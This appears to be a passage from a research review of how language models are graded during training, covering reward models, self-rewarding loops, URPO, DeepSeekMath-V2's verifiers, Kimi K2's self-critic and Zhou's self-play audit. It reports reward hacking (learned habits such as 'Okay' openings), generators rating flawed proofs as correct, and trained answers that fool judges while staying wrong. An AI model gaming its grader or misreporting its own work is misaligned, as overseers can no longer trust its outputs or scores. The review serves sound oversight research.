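Baldo and colleagues trained a policy of the same size for 200 steps each on counselling and story writing. The reward models for counselling had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, and those for story writing from the preferences of people comparing stories. Separate benchmarks then scored the policy's work from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

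| Training signal | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its quality rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Late in training, the reward model gave higher scores on both tasks to the policy trained without penalties, although that policy did worse on the benchmarks.

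The reward model had often rewarded silly habits. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In one conversation, a client said he had met his wife after her dentist's appointment and they had eaten ice cream. The policy trained without penalties asked what she had been like "on that first date", while the one trained with Dynalize asked whether they had gone somewhere special.

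A developer could also stop training when quality peaks, which requires no extra work apart from the benchmark tests. Still, even Dynalize's final policies beat the best ones from the reward model alone. But Dynalize slowed the decline rather than stopping it, since both of its final scores are below its best.

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the benchmarks, so its grades might have favoured answers that avoided the faults it had listed. Baldo and colleagues checked this for counselling by having two other models grade the same conversations, and the advantage was at least as large with each of them. They report no similar check for the stories, so that result is less well supported.

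In their most useful experiment for choosing an overseer, they tried to fix the reward model itself. They took counselling answers that scored well and triggered no penalties, and paired each with an answer to the same prompt that did trigger one. They added about 15,000 of these comparisons to the original 30,000, trained a new reward model on the full set, and started the policy again. Quality rose and then fell as before, and most of the bad habits were new.

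The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so that kind of accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable a reward model remains once a policy trains against it. Updating a frozen reward model once isn't enough either, because the policy can find whatever faults remain. Dynalize continues to search for faults, but it can only penalise a habit that has already appeared in several answers, so it would be little use against a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises.

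An option that takes more compute is to train the grader against a second model that tries to fool it before the policy does. *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk Noam Brown gave from Stephen McAleer's slides, describes this approach. McAleer argues that developers will need to put a lot of compute into such graders, because capable agents will eventually outsmart small, simple monitors. Brown is less sure, since monitoring a task is easier than doing it.

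Using forks would keep the compute needed for even this fairly low. Suppose the grader and its attacker are both forks of our 70-billion-parameter policy, and each writes and trains on 10 billion tokens. Together they would use about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining, or about 18% with a trillion tokens each. The harder problem is that this training needs tasks with known answers, to establish when the grader has been fooled. Brown warns that a grader might become robust on those tasks but remain easy to fool on others. Developers use reward models for tasks such as counselling and story writing because those tasks have no answer key.

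## One model as policy and reward model: the URPO experiment

If a policy graded its own answers, its judgment might improve along with them, whereas a frozen reward model stays the same.

### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples whose scores agreed with people's rankings. Each round of self-training then had four steps.

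1. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt.
2. It scored every answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers averaged the scores.
3. The best and worst answers to a prompt became a training pair.
4. The model trained to prefer the better one, using DPO, a method that learns from such pairs without a reward model.

Two rounds raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests with GPT-4 as the grader. The model also became better at judging answers, putting 81.7% of pairs in the same order as people did, up from 78.7%, although it had seen no new grading examples. The original grading examples had improved its judgment much more, since the figure without them was 65.1%.

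The answers more than doubled in average length, which may explain part of the higher win rate. The gains were smaller in maths and reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which an answer's reward is the log of the probability the model already assigns to it. If such a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, training favours the right one, but it favours the wrong one if the percentages are reversed.

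The self-rewarding loop never trains the model to grade, so its grading may improve more slowly than its answers. Further rounds would then teach it little, or teach it to exploit its own grading mistakes. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) proposed fixing this by having the model grade the same answer several times, compare pairs of its own judgments to choose the more accurate one, and train on those choices. Four rounds raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with the same controls on length.

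This extra layer of judging soon developed problems. After one round, the model chose the judgment that gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. The average score it gave answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds, and the model's improved agreement with human rankings didn't last. A separate judge did no better, though. When Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times as large, chose the training pairs, the win rate after one round was 24.6% instead of 27.9%, perhaps because Starling favored long answers.

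### How URPO trains both skills

Lu and colleagues argue that a model needs outside preference data to learn to judge, because otherwise it may exploit weaknesses in its own grading. Their method, URPO (Unified Reward & Policy Optimization), trains one model on batches that mix three kinds of data.

| Data | What the model does | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and coding problems | Answers them | A program checks the answer |
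| Sets of answers that people or other AI models have ranked | Writes a score for each answer | Agreement with the ranking |
| Open-ended requests | Answers them, then scores its own answers | Its own scores |

The model writes eight outputs for each prompt. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes an output more likely if its reward is above the average for the eight and less likely if it is below. The model also writes its scores for a set of answers as text, so the same algorithm can train it to score.

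The reward for judging is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / number of pairs.

Suppose the outside ranking puts A first, B second and C third. There are three pairs to get right.

| Model's scores for A, B, C | A and B | A and C | B and C | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 3 | Right | Right | Right | 1 |
| 8, 8, 3 | Tied | Right | Right | 2/3 |
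| 6, 9, 3 | Wrong | Right | Right | 1/3 |
| 3, 6, 9 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −1 |

If the model scores A and B as tied, it earns 2/3, the same as it would earn on average by guessing their order. It therefore has no incentive to report a difference that it can't detect.

For open-ended requests, the model reads all eight of its answers in one prompt and writes a score for each. GRPO uses these scores directly as rewards and compares them within the group, so adding a point to every score changes nothing. This prevents the kind of score inflation that spoiled meta-rewarding.

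But Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores, and the size of the gaps between them also matters. If the right order is A, B, C, then scores of 9, 8, 2 and of 9, 3, 2 both give a τ of 1. Used as rewards, the first set puts B 1.67 points above the average, so training makes B more likely. The second puts B 1.67 points below the average, so training makes it less likely. The outside rankings therefore teach the model which answer is better, but not whether a middling answer should become more or less likely.

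Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended requests for the first 100 training steps so that the model would learn to judge before its judgments were used as rewards. To let the model explore, they omitted the penalty that InstructGPT used to keep its policy close to its reference model. Without it, the model was also freer to drift.

### Against a separate reward model

For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the same preference data. This model also wrote out scores for several answers at once, and they used it to train a policy on the reasoning problems and open-ended requests. The table gives AlpacaEval scores, with GPT-4o as the grader, and the average score on six maths tests.

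| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Maths, separate judge | Maths, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, already fine-tuned on instructions | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO did better on AlpacaEval from every starting point. The 2.6-point gap in the first row is only about 21 of the 805 requests, but the pattern across the four rows is more convincing. The maths results are much less consistent. The three-point advantage on Qwen2.5-7B almost disappeared when the model had already been instruction-tuned, and on Qwen3-8B training with the separate judge did slightly better.

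When Lu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama 3.1 8B, training became unstable and performance collapsed. So they switched to OctoThinker, the version of Llama in the table, which had extra training on reasoning data. They concluded that a base model needs some competence before this kind of training can work. This is likely to matter especially when a model grades its own answers, since a weak model both answers and grades poorly.

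Lu and colleagues also report that URPO produced a better judge than the one it replaced, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the answer marked as better. However, that score comes from a different model than the one in the first row of the table. This model trained without open-ended requests, so it never learned from its own grades, and it scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. The paper gives no RewardBench score for the model trained on all three kinds of data.

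### What each kind of data contributed

Runs that each left out one kind of data give a better idea of where the gains came from. All of them started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | Maths | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| All three kinds | 44.84 | 35.66 | Not reported |
| No open-ended requests | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| No reasoning problems | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
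| No preference data | Not reported | Not reported | 62.39 |

The most important result is in the last row, where the model trained without outside rankings was only about five points better at judging than the untrained base. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards aren't enough to create a reliable judge, at least when training starts from a base model. This fits the 2024 result, where most of the improvement in judging came from the human-ranked examples. URPO removes the separate reward model but still needs the preference data used to train one.

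The model seems to have learned from the scores it assigned itself. It scored three points above the base model on AlpacaEval when its training included open-ended requests, and ten points below when it didn't. The model trained without reasoning problems still scored 84.70 on RewardBench, which suggests that a model can learn from its own grades without ruining its judgment.

Self-grading probably doesn't explain the maths gains. A program graded the maths in both pipelines, and the model that never graded its own answers still averaged 35.03, above the 32.66 with the separate judge. Practice at ranking answers may have helped the model reason. If so, a developer could give a policy the same practice and still have another model grade it.

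The separate judge was also at a disadvantage, because it trained only on preference data while URPO's judge trained on reasoning problems as well. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning problems would improve a standalone reward model. A fairer test would train the separate judge on the reasoning problems too, and give its policy the same ranking practice. Any remaining difference would be due to merging the policy and judge into one model, but Lu and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

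### Does judging help with answering?

Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the two skills improve each other, because a model that reasons better is a better judge and a better judge gives more useful rewards. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the skills separately by training one copy of each model to solve maths problems and another only to say whether its own solutions were correct. A program supplied the correct verdicts. The judging scores below are for solutions by a different model.

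| Qwen2.5 model | Maths, trained to answer | Maths, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The models' answers improved about as much from training to judge as from training to answer, and with training to judge, the 7B model needed only about a quarter as many tokens per problem. Training to answer didn't reliably improve judging, and it made the 3B model a worse judge. So the developer can't rely on a policy that learns only to answer to become a better overseer as it becomes more capable, and has to keep training its judgment as well.

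How the developer combines the two tasks also matters. Chen and colleagues found that the 7B model's average maths score fell from 38.9 to 37.2 when they mixed both tasks in every training step, but rose to 40.3 when they alternated between them. URPO mixes its tasks in every batch and still did well, though its judging task is somewhat different.

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) also trained one model for both jobs. A rule-based checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the method reuses the marked answers to teach the model to judge, compare and correct answers. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, training on answering alone lowered the average judging score from 45.3 to 44.4, and training on judging alone lowered it to 42.0. Training on both raised it to 46.0, and the full method reached 57.3 and also gave the best maths results. This is good evidence for teaching one model both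 skills, but not for letting a model assign its own rewards, because the checker supplied the rewards throughout.

The same approach did badly on code. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) applied it to a 3-billion-parameter coding model and compared it with ordinary training, which rewards programs for passing their tests. Success on the training problems rose, but after five rounds the model solved 77.1% of problems in HumanEval, a separate coding test. The original model and the one given ordinary training both solved 79.6%. By a standard measure, the approach also moved the model's outputs about 34 times as far from the original's as ordinary training did.

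The gap on HumanEval is only about four problems and comes from a single run of each method. Most of the additional training was on repairing faulty code, with one-twentieth as much weight on comparing answers, so the experiment is better evidence about combining unlike tasks than about judging. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving the generator and the evaluator separate LoRA add-ons to one base model, which would make the evaluator a fork.

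### Savings and blind spots

Lu and colleagues say that URPO "significantly reduces operational overhead" because it needs one model in memory and one training job, but they report no measurements of compute, memory or time. URPO probably saves some memory, but a third of the data in the main run was for training the model to judge, so the reward model's training was moved into the policy's run rather than avoided. Liu and colleagues say that a separate reward model roughly doubles GPU cost, but they too give no measurements, and they compare it with a rule-based checker, not with a model that judges its own answers.

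URPO's tests measure how highly GPT-4o rates the answers, whether the maths is right, and whether the judge agrees with existing preferences. As with the counselling reward models, a good score for agreement doesn't guarantee a good training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a fine-tuned judge that reasons before giving its verdict peaked at a quality rating of 803, then fell to 501. That was below the 542 reached by a policy trained with the same kind of judge that hadn't been fine-tuned.

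None of URPO's experiments tests whether the model favours itself on matters its graders can't check. A general bias toward its own work would have no effect in training, because the model only compares its own answers with one another. But if four of the eight answers cite an obscure report that doesn't exist, and the model scores those four higher, training makes invented citations more common. The outside rankings would correct this only if they included similar answers and the people or models doing the ranking had noticed the problem. GPT-4o might also prefer answers with these citations, which would raise the AlpacaEval score.

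## Verifiers trained separately and then merged with the generator: DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2

Mathematical proofs are a good test of whether a model can learn to grade itself honestly. A program that checks only the final answer will miss a faulty step in a proof that reaches a true conclusion, and many proofs have no final answer to check. But an expert can usually say which step fails, which nobody can do for a story. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to find faults in proofs, used it to train a model that writes proofs, and then combined the two.

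### A verifier, and a check on the verifier

DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, and one of its existing models wrote solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of the solutions, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score. In reinforcement learning, its reward was

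1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is its own score and s is the mathematicians'. This leaves a loophole. Suppose a proof by induction deserves 0 because its first case is false. The verifier earns full reward if it complains about a division by zero that isn't in the proof, as long as it also gives a 0. Its scores would look excellent, but anyone who tried to repair a proof from its comments would be wasting their time.

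Shao and colleagues therefore also had mathematicians grade the verifier's comments, and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier's grades were used both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, so some of the rise may only reflect the verifier learning to write comments that the meta-verifier grades highly. DeepSeek also trained the verifier on the meta-verifier's data, so a single model could do both jobs.

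### When the generator grades its own proofs

DeepSeek then trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. Each generator started from the verifier's weights, so its overseer was a frozen copy of its initial version.

When Shao and colleagues prompted a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. It could fix flaws that the verifier pointed out. They don't report how often the generator rated a flawed proof correct.

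If this generator also began as a copy of the verifier, its lenient assessments are unlikely to come from an inability to judge proofs. Rewarding a model only for its proofs gives it no incentive to keep judging them well, and one of Chen and colleagues' models likewise became a worse judge when it was trained only to answer. Writing the assessment straight after the proof may also have made the generator more lenient. Shao and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

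Their solution was to keep the outside verifier and pay the generator for assessing itself accurately. Provided that the response followed the required format, the reward was

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)q,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and q is the meta-verification grade for its self-assessment. The table shows the reward when q is 1.

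| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that fails to prove something gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for hiding it. It also gets more reward for a correct proof, so training encourages it to look for faults and fix them before it finishes.

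The second row is a problem, though, because the reward depends on the verifier's assessment of the proof, which can be wrong. If the verifier misses a flaw and the generator reports it, the generator loses 0.24 for a correct report. The prompt warns the generator, "If you cheat, we will know", but this is true only of the faults that the verifier can find. When the verifier misses a fault, training rewards the generator for agreeing with the mistaken assessment.

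### Labels from extra effort

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler. The verifier misses more of them in a single attempt, and experts take longer to label each proof. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier check each proof many times.

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the model reviews that analysis m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm it.
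3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault survives review, the label is 1.
5. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, sixteen independent analyses have an 81% chance of finding it at least once. They also produce more false alarms, which is why the reviews are necessary. Reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one. The next verifier trains on the labels and learns to find, in a single analysis, flaws that the previous verifier needed many analyses to find.

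In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no rate of agreement. The 81% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent, and attempts by one model never quite are. If the verifier can't recognise some kind of flaw, it will miss it even in a thousand attempts, and the faulty proof will go into the training data with a perfect score. Without experts to settle the doubtful cases, the procedure would presumably discard them, although they might have taught the verifier the most.

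Before each new round, DeepSeek combined the verifier's and generator's skills in a single model by *rejection fine-tuning*, which means sampling many outputs, keeping the good ones and training on them. The next verifier started from this model, and the next generator started from that verifier.

### Results with one model

In the competition tests, published in the paper in November 2025, the final generator wrote and checked the proofs by itself. It began each problem by writing 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that had found faults, and wrote a new proof from every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

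| Competition | Problems solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results were good enough for gold medals. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

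Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's opinion of itself. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. This is strong evidence that a model can do difficult work and still judge it well if an outside verifier has trained it to. Shao and colleagues didn't run the same search with a separate verifier, so the results aren't evidence that merging the verifier with the generator was better than keeping them apart.

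On 91 easier problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. This comparison deserves much less weight because DeepSeek's own final verifier did the grading, and DeepSeekMath-V2 had an advantage from being trained to satisfy a series of such verifiers.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Most requests can't be graded as strictly as a proof. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model it released in 2025, on many such requests, including creative writing and research reports. Moonshot's Kimi website describes a "self-judging mechanism" in which the model acts as its own critic.

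Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data so that it would start out as a competent judge. In reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a request, and the critic ranks them by comparing two at a time against a set of rubrics. There are three kinds:

- Core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and objectivity.
- Prescriptive rubrics ban particular tricks. A response may not open by praising the user's question, and it may not explain why it is a good response.
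- Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

Some rubrics are mandatory, and K2 can weigh the others against its own judgment. The prescriptive rubrics resemble Dynalize's penalties, except that Dynalize added new penalties whenever it detected a bad habit.

The rubrics discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single direct answer. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result, which matters for oversight. DeepSeek rewarded its generator for admitting faults, while K2's critic may penalise K2 for expressing doubt. A separate judge with the same rubrics would do the same, so using a separate model wouldn't help.

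To stop the critic from drifting, Moonshot keeps training it on tasks with checkable answers. If K2 writes eight solutions to a coding problem and three pass the tests, the critic can learn to prefer those three. Because the solutions come from the current policy, the critic adapts as the policy changes, which a frozen reward model can't do. Moonshot expects the improved judgment to carry over to tasks without right answers.

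Some of what a critic learns from coding problems may transfer to judging essays, since finding a contradiction in a program is related to finding one in an essay. But coding problems won't correct a critic that has started to score overwritten prose highly. The URPO experiment also gives little reason to expect much transfer. Its judge did almost as well in a run without reasoning problems as in one with them, although the two runs also differed in other ways.

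In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, after more than 3,000 votes. So self-judging didn't ruin the model, but we can't tell from the ranking how much it contributed. Moonshot also trained another model to judge K2's answers by finding factual claims that weren't supported by the material K2 had been given.

Using K2 as the critic saves memory, because a second copy of its 1.04 trillion parameters would take about a terabyte at one byte each. But judging still takes a lot of compute. If the critic compared every pair among eight responses, it would read each response seven times. By the rule for estimating compute, this would take 14 operations per token for each parameter in use, compared with 8 for writing the response and training on it.

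It also isn't clear whether the critic and the policy always had the same weights. Moonshot describes the critic both as K2 itself and as a model that Moonshot refines during training, so the critic could have been either the live policy or a fork of it.

### How much of this is amplification

DeepSeek's labelling procedure is the closest a laboratory system has come to the cycle that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. The verifier, given many attempts and reviews, corresponds to Amp(M), and training the next verifier on the resulting labels corresponds to distillation. Each generation of the verifier gives the next a better training target. The overseer stays ahead of the generator by spending more compute on each judgment, and DeepSeek doesn't have to pretrain a second model.

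The largest difference is the absence of the human whose thinking Hubinger hoped would make amplification safe. DeepSeek's mathematicians supplied the early scores, and a vote-counting rule produced the later ones. If the cycle ran long enough, it would approach a verifier that agrees with its own majority vote, which might be correct or only consistent.

The extra effort also differs in kind, because H splits a question into easier ones while each of DeepSeek's analyses covers the whole proof. Suppose a proof applies a lemma to negative numbers, but the lemma holds only for positive ones. H could ask one helper what the lemma covers and another where the proof uses it. DeepSeek's procedure finds the flaw only if a single analysis identifies both facts. The reviews do split off an easier question, but only after an analysis has found the fault.

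Proofs also avoid the problem of informed oversight. Everything that makes a proof valid or invalid is in its text, so the verifier, unlike the judge of the copied novel, doesn't need to know how the generator produced it. DeepSeek's success shows that extra effort can produce good labels when the overseer has all the evidence. It doesn't show whether a self-overseer would know what a model was leaving out. Neither the verifier nor K2's critic inspects the internals of the model it judges.

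K2 has less in common with amplification. Its critic improves because programs supply correct answers, rather than because an earlier critic did more work. The hand-written program in the 2018 experiments also looked up facts, but those facts were part of the question it was answering. K2's checkable problems are separate from the essays its critic judges, so getting the problems right doesn't guarantee that the critic judges the essays well.

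### One network or two in 2026

DeepSeek has moved from two networks to one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes its earlier stand-alone judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which wrote out principles and criticisms before scoring an answer. It could judge an answer several times and take a vote, guided by another reward model. In one case in the paper, the judge failed because it couldn't accurately assess real-time data.

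In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy is also the judge for tasks that are hard to check. It grades attempts against rubrics, replacing the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning trains the judging and the answering together. DeepSeek says it chose this approach because the model can use its own reasoning ability when it judges, which makes the scores more robust, and because it needs only a small but diverse set of human annotations. DeepSeek gives no figures with this explanation. Saving memory is probably another reason, since the larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters.

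DeepSeek still trains some models separately and merges them afterwards, but it now divides them by subject, with specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. A single student model then learns from more than ten of these specialists.

Moonshot's practice is harder to classify because *Kimi K2.5* (2026) doesn't say whether its judges share weights with the policy. The paper presents them as an extension of K2's self-critique, and Moonshot uses them for coding and search agents as well as chat. It uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't succeed by exploiting just one. For some visual puzzles, the judge was the original Kimi K2, an earlier model from the same family as the one in training.

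Elsewhere in the same training, Moonshot kept two sets of weights. K2.5 learns to direct sub-agents, which are frozen copies of earlier checkpoints. Moonshot froze them because a failure could come from either the director or a sub-agent, and because training both together was unstable. Although the sub-agents aren't overseers, the same concerns apply to a judge. If the policy and the judge both change, a higher score may mean better answers or more lenient scoring.

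Experiments on small models give conflicting results about how much a developer loses by using one network. *Grad2Reward* (2026) tests a method that turns a judge's overall verdict into more detailed rewards. On four sets of medical, scientific and research questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned nearly as much from judging itself as from judges with 7, 8 or 30 billion parameters. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that a 4-billion-parameter policy improved more with larger judges, even beyond its own size, at least when the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. When judges reasoned first, larger ones helped less consistently.

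A developer who uses one network to both generate and judge answers can't use a larger model as the judge. This is a disadvantage for a small model, because much larger ones are available to judge it. It matters less when DeepSeek or Moonshot trains its largest model, since neither has a bigger one of its own. They can still have the judge check each answer more times, as DeepSeek did with proofs.

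## Training a model against its own judgments: the self-play audit

DeepSeek and Moonshot both used outside checks to correct their self-judging models. Experts scored the early proofs, and tests checked the code. A developer with neither could still train a model on its own verdicts, as in the self-rewarding experiments, but would have only those verdicts to judge whether the model was improving. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model this way and kept an answer key hidden from it to find out how far its verdicts could differ from the correct answers.

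### A hidden answer key

The main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The training loop was much like the self-rewarding one. In each round, the model answered 128 problems four times each and marked every answer as a pass or a fail without seeing the answer key. It then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had passed.

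Zhou tested the model on 1,319 other problems before and after training. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou extended training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly moved.

A model that judges itself might become more lenient as it trains. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model judge the trained model's answers to a smaller set of 128 problems. The original model accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after it, so the answers had become more convincing. An 8-billion-parameter model started out much stricter, accepting 44% of its wrong answers, but ended up accepting 93%. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before, with tidy working and bad arithmetic.

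In a control experiment, Zhou kept the same training method but took the reward from the answer key instead of from the model's own judgments. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the judge did not become more generous. The problem therefore came from the self-assigned reward rather than from DPO.

### How large the gap can get

A success rate of 20% is very low for this model on these problems, because Zhou deliberately switched off its usual written reasoning and had it return only a final answer and a short trace of its working. This left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing, without changing the task or the judge. When the model could reason first, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, and training opened a gap of only 9 to 13 percentage points between its pass rate and its accuracy.

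The size of the gap has a simple limit. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *m* the share of right answers it rejects. The pass rate is

p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f,

and subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

p − a = (1 − a)f − am.

Since *f* can't be more than 1 and *am* can't be less than 0, the gap can't be more than 1 − a.

Suppose the model answers 1,000 problems. Before training, it gets 209 right and 791 wrong. The judge accepts about 201 of the right answers and 515 of the wrong ones. That makes 716 in total, 507 more than the model got right. After training, the model gets 202 right, but the judge accepts 938. Even if the judge accepts every right answer, it must also accept 736 of the 798 wrong ones, or about 92%.

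| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, maths without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B, maths without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, maths with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The gap on TruthfulQA is negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

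The limit is only arithmetic, since no judge can pass more than 100% of the answers. The experiment shows how close training can get to it. Zhou calculates the limit from accuracy before training, which works only if accuracy doesn't fall, and it did fall in some of Wang's runs. With a separate OLMo judge of 1 billion parameters, the smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly everything. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy reached 98 points, although the starting accuracy would have suggested a limit of 67.

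Zhou calculates an early-warning score before training by multiplying the share of answers that are wrong by the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepts. The 4-billion-parameter model's score is 0.791 × 0.651, or about 0.51. Llama 3.1 8B scored much lower as its own judge because it accepted only 13% of its wrong answers, and its verdicts drifted less in training. Wang calculated the same score for eight pairs of policy and judge. It ranked them fairly well by how badly the judge was eventually fooled, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A developer needs known correct answers to some questions to calculate the score.

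Hard problems can produce the same low accuracy without any handicap. Zhou gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 120 recent programming problems and let it reason at length. With one program per problem, the share of programs the model judged correct was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When Zhou instead took the program the model rated highest out of 16, the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%, but the gap grew to 59 points without any training.

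### Other judges, same mistakes

Zhou had four other models mark the 4-billion-parameter model's answers from before and after training, and also formed a panel of models from three families that passed an answer only if every member passed it. The figures below come from one of the three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right answers accepted, after |
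|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

Although the model trained only on its own verdicts, every other judge also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. Of these judges, Llama rejected the most wrong answers, but it also rejected a third of the right ones. Qwen3-14B was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong ones. The panel's 55% was the lowest of three runs, which averaged 65%.

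The panel failed more because all three members got worse during training than because they shared errors. Even if they had made their mistakes independently, they would have passed 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers. On 255 problems, all three accepted a wrong answer after training but had not all accepted the model's earlier answer. On 117 of those, none of them had accepted the earlier answer.

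Zhou's explanation is that a judge with no answer key scores how plausible an answer looks. Zhou proves that if plausibility alone drives every judge's verdict, making a wrong answer more plausible can't lower its chance of passing, provided the voting rule never counts an extra vote in favour against an answer. The assumption about plausibility is only roughly true. Wang found that wrong answers that fooled a small Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled larger Qwen judges also fooled the Llama judge to some extent. An unrelated judge may therefore be most useful for catching mistakes that only a weak judge would miss.

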